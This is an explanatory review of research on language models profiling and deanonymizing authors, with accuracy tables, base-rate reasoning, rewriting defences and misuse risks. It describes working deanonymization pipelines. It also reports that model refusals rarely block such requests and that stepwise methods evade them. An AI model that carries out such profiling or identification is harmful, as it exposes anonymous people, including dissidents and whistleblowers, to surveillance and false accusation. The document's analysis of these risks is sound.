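In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether general-purpose language models could profile people without being specially trained to do so. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight traits, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. The researchers estimate that people would take 240 times as long and cost 100 times as much.

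Many of the clues came from the content of the comments. One commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed them in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. Software that removes personal information didn't prevent profiling, because the models could still infer traits from local slang and other context.

The researchers decided the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the 85% measures how often the models agreed with careful human readers on traits those readers could work out. The researchers also placed about three quarters of the answers in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The models would probably do much worse on people who reveal little about themselves.

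AutoProfiler (2025), a more recent system, used four cooperating language-model agents to extract sensitive traits with a similar accuracy of 85–92%, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026).

Embeddings designed to capture style are much less sensitive to traits. *STEB* includes nine demographic datasets, with labels such as age, gender, education, ethnicity, politics and first language. Rivera Soto and colleagues report an average over three of them, out of 100:

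| Representation | Demographic score |
|---|---|
| STAR | 41.0 |
| MSR | 37.1 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 35.3 |
| StyleDistance | 33.7 |
| Stylometric features | 32.4 |
| Function words | 31.6 |
| E5-large-v2 (semantic) | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (semantic) | 26.9 |

These scores are not accuracies, so STAR's 41 doesn't mean it gets a writer's age right 41% of the time. *STEB* tests many of its labelled datasets by both clustering, where guessing scores about 0, and pair classification, where guessing scores about 50. If the demographic score averages the two, guessing would score about 25, and STAR's 41, the best score, would be only 16 points higher.

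A classifier trained on writers of known age or gender might still do well with these embeddings. Topic may also explain part of the scores, since teenagers write more about school than pensioners do, and a semantic embedding scores close to several of the style embeddings.

Widespread use of language models could make style a worse guide to an author's traits. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that when models polish or rewrite a text, they keep its core content but make its style more uniform. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50% (about 11–29% in standard deviation). The imitation experiments offer less direct evidence that such editing makes different people's writing more alike.

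Rewriting also strengthened patterns associated with dominant characteristics and weakened others. A profiler who relied on style might therefore wrongly place many writers in the dominant group. Content clues such as the Hull depot would mostly survive the rewriting.

### Inferred traits in data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues conclude that all the traits they tested qualify, because someone could combine them with other information to identify a person. On this reading, a company that infers a forum user's income is handling personal data even if the user never mentioned money. The researchers describe US definitions as less rigorous, though these also cover sensitive information such as race, religion and sexual orientation.

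This interpretation comes from computer scientists, not a court. The definition determines only whether the regulation applies, and the regulation's other rules determine whether a company may lawfully make a particular inference.

### How the number of candidates changes the odds

Identification is usually harder than profiling because there are so many possible authors. Suppose that one of N people wrote a text, that all of them are equally likely at first, and that a comparison of style gives a likelihood ratio of LR in favour of one of them. The probability that this person is the author is:

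probability = LR / (LR + N − 1)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 sounds decisive, but its effect depends on the size of the pool:

| Candidates | Probability that the suspect is the author |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A large pool of possible authors contains other people who write the same way. If the real author is sure to match the text and one in 1,000 other people also matches it, a pool of 10,000 contains about ten innocent people who match. A suspect who matches is then one of about eleven people who do.

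Content can shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose the text also reveals that its author works in a particular office, and only 50 of the 10,000 candidates do, including the suspect. The same likelihood ratio now gives a 95% probability that the suspect wrote the text. This assumes that colleagues don't write more alike than other people, which may be wrong if they follow the same house style. The formula also assumes that the real author is in the pool.

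### A stylometry-assisted agent

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines classical stylometry with a language model to identify journalists. The agent gives GPT-4.1 twelve features of the texts it compares. Ordinary software calculates nine of them, including average word and sentence length, the number of different words, the number of punctuation marks and a readability score. The model supplies the other three: how positive the text is, how subjective it is, and a short description of its style.

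The articles came from two large news collections, one of which has more than 2.5 million articles, with over 13,000 named authors. In one test, the agent had to pick out a target journalist's articles from a set in which half were by other people. With 500 known articles by the target, its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.68 for prompting the model to compare the writing without the measurements. With ten known articles, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.65. The agent's F1 also fell when there were more targets, to 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten.

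In a harder test with no target, the agent first drew up a shortlist, normally of 20 people, and then ranked them. When it relied on web searches and the model's own knowledge, the shortlist included the real author only 1.2% of the time. With a database of journalists' earlier articles, this rose to 78%, or 93% for a shortlist of 100. The table shows the final results with the database.

| Method of comparison | Real author ranked first | Real author in top three |
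|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Prompting alone | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Prompting with stylometric features | 7.8% | 15.6% |

The measurements helped. When the real author was on the shortlist, the agent ranked them first 12.5% of the time. Prompting alone did so 5.6% of the time, hardly better than the 5% expected from picking one of 20 names at random.

Zhang and Zhang did not test a style embedding such as LUAR or a classifier trained on the journalists' articles, so it is less clear how the agent compares with the best alternatives. Some of their features also depend on length, since a long article contains more distinct words than a short one. The agent may therefore partly be recognising the usual format of a journalist's work.

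### Linking accounts at scale

Earlier researchers, such as Narayanan and colleagues in 2012, tried to identify authors at internet scale using stylometry. Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on content instead. Their system uses language models to summarise what each account reveals about its owner, then searches for accounts with similar summaries. It uses a stronger model to examine the closest matches, and it can decline to answer.

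The researchers tested three kinds of match. The last column shows how many people the system matched correctly when it skipped uncertain cases so that 99% of the answers it gave were right.

| What the system had to match | Candidates | People matched |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News | 89,000 | 45% |
| Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about 33% |
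| Reddit users' film opinions in different forums | 9,781 | 2.8% |

An older method, which compares structured information such as job titles or film ratings, matched almost nobody at this level of precision. The film test was hard because the system had only users' opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At a looser setting with 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

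In the Hacker News test, again with 90% of answers right, the share of people found fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. This drop is smaller than one might expect, but it fits the office example, since a few specific facts about someone's career can rule out almost everyone else.

These percentages probably overstate the risk to careful people. The Hacker News users had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers then removed names and links to create the test. Someone who wants to stay anonymous would probably have revealed less. A smaller test used real anonymous interviews with scientists about their use of AI. An agent with web access appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists and misidentify two others, but the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

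In the tests with a fixed pool, everyone the system looked for was also among the candidates. Often the person won't be there, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of answers that would then be right:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the share of people who are in the pool. For those people, TPR is how often the system finds the right match and FMR is how often it names someone else. FPIR is how often it names anyone for a person who isn't in the pool.

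The researchers report that a simpler version of their system would still find at least 9% of the people in the pool, with 90% of its answers right, even if π were only one in 10,000. The evidence for this is weak, because that precision requires no more than about one false match per million people outside the pool, and the test included only 5,000 such people. A single false match among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%.

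### Naming an author from a single text

A current language model may not need a database or a web search to identify an author, because it learned about many writers in training. *Frontier models need only one text* tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Given one review and no list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 5% of the time.

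On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable's accuracy at identifying the reviewer rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

The risk of being identified varies widely between authors. On new Reddit comments, Fable named the right account 31% of the time overall. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% for people with none. With new fiction, it recognised every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, but only 4% of those without a profile there. A novelist who publishes under a new pen name is therefore at much greater risk than someone who rarely writes online.

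A model's rating of how familiar a person is also helps to predict whether it can recognise their writing. Fable identified 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. More computing time for reasoning helped most with people between these extremes. For Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

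Content seems to explain much of this success. In a separate collection of published reviews, Fable identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. However, many of these reviews were machine-written, and Fable hardly ever named the reviewer correctly from those. On the conference reviews, its explanations for correct answers more often mentioned technical arguments and earlier research, while those for wrong answers more often mentioned layout. This is only moderate evidence, because a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, Fable mentioned both the subject matter and the use of sentence fragments without a grammatical subject.

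### Rewriting as privacy protection

If a model can recognise someone's style, one defence is to have another model rewrite the text. *Frontier models need only one text* tested this by having Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make them less recognisable while keeping their content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then tried to name the authors.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Originals identified | Rewrites identified |
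|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews | Both, separately | about 41% | about 15% |
| Published peer reviews | Both, separately | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting did much to hide who wrote unpublished reviews but hardly anything to hide who wrote research papers, whose subject and findings stay the same when reworded. It also did little to hide well-known writers. Opus correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by authors very familiar to it, and still attributed 27 or 28 correctly after rewriting.

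Zhang and Zhang tried a more targeted defence. Their agent reports which features made an author recognisable, such as specialist vocabulary or sentence structure, and turns them into instructions for rewriting the article. When the agent had to recognise one target journalist, ordinary paraphrasing reduced its F1 from 0.83 to 0.76, and guided rewriting reduced it to 0.56. In the test without a target, the real author was in the top three for 15.6% of articles before rewriting, 3.5% after ordinary paraphrasing and 1.2% after guided rewriting.

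These results may be too optimistic, because the same agent gave the advice and then tried to recognise the author. If a rewrite changes the features this agent measures, a method that uses other features could still recognise the author.

It is also unclear how much the rewrites change the meaning. Zhang and Zhang used embeddings to check that each rewrite stayed close in meaning to the original, but they give no figures. Even a rewrite with high similarity could differ in an important way. "The director approved the payment" and "the director apparently approved the payment" would probably get very similar vectors, but adding "apparently" could ruin a whistleblower's complaint.

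Removing content clues has a more obvious drawback. If a whistleblower describes a meeting that only four people attended, changing the wording won't increase the number of suspects, and leaving out the meeting may remove the evidence. A detector may also flag the rewritten text as machine-written, which could make readers doubt a true account.

Other defences are limited too. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but when the researchers used Anthropic's model Fable through a programming interface, it refused or its provider blocked the request for only 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments. Through the coding tool Claude Code, Fable gave no answer for 323 of the same comments, so more frequent refusals are at least possible. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a determined attacker,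 because each step of their method resembles ordinary work such as summarising or searching.

### Fraud investigations and false accusations

The same methods have legitimate uses. An online shop could look for one person behind hundreds of fake reviews, and a social network could check whether a group of supposedly independent commentators is really one writer. Neither has to name anyone, because showing that the accounts have the same writer is enough to remove them. Forensic linguists also helped to expose Jamie Starbuck, who sent emails in his murdered wife's name.

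It is uncertain how well the new systems would work against organised deception. The tests above used ordinary people, who mention their jobs and hobbies without thinking about it. A professional fraudster can invent these details or have a language model write every post. A close match in style between model-written posts might only mean that two unrelated people use the same model.

Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use systems that identify anonymous authors against dissidents, journalists and activists, and that criminals could use them to personalise scams. A skilled investigator could already find many of the same clues, but might need hours for each person. The researchers' web-searching agent cost $1 to $4 per profile and correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users. At that price, a government could investigate everyone who posts in a forum instead of a few chosen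 targets.

That agent also named the wrong person 25 times. A model's confidence helps identify such mistakes, but not reliably enough to justify an accusation. On recently published texts, Fable's answers were right 87% of the time when its reported confidence was at least 25%. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a reported confidence of at least 80%, but at that rate a search through a million texts would produce about 3,000 confident false accusations.

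Asking a model the same question again is not a reliable way to check its answer. In five runs on Reddit comments, Fable gave the same account every time for 32.6% of the comments. That account was correct for 25% of all the comments, so nearly a quarter of the consistent answers were wrong.

Someone could also deliberately frame an innocent person by imitating their writing. Given only usernames and the forums they posted in, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each account. For 74 of the 166 accounts that were very familiar to it and that it could recognise from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. Opus both wrote and judged the imitations, so another model or a human expert might not have made the same mistakes. But an investigator who relied on Opus alone could have blamed the real user for comments that Opus wrote.
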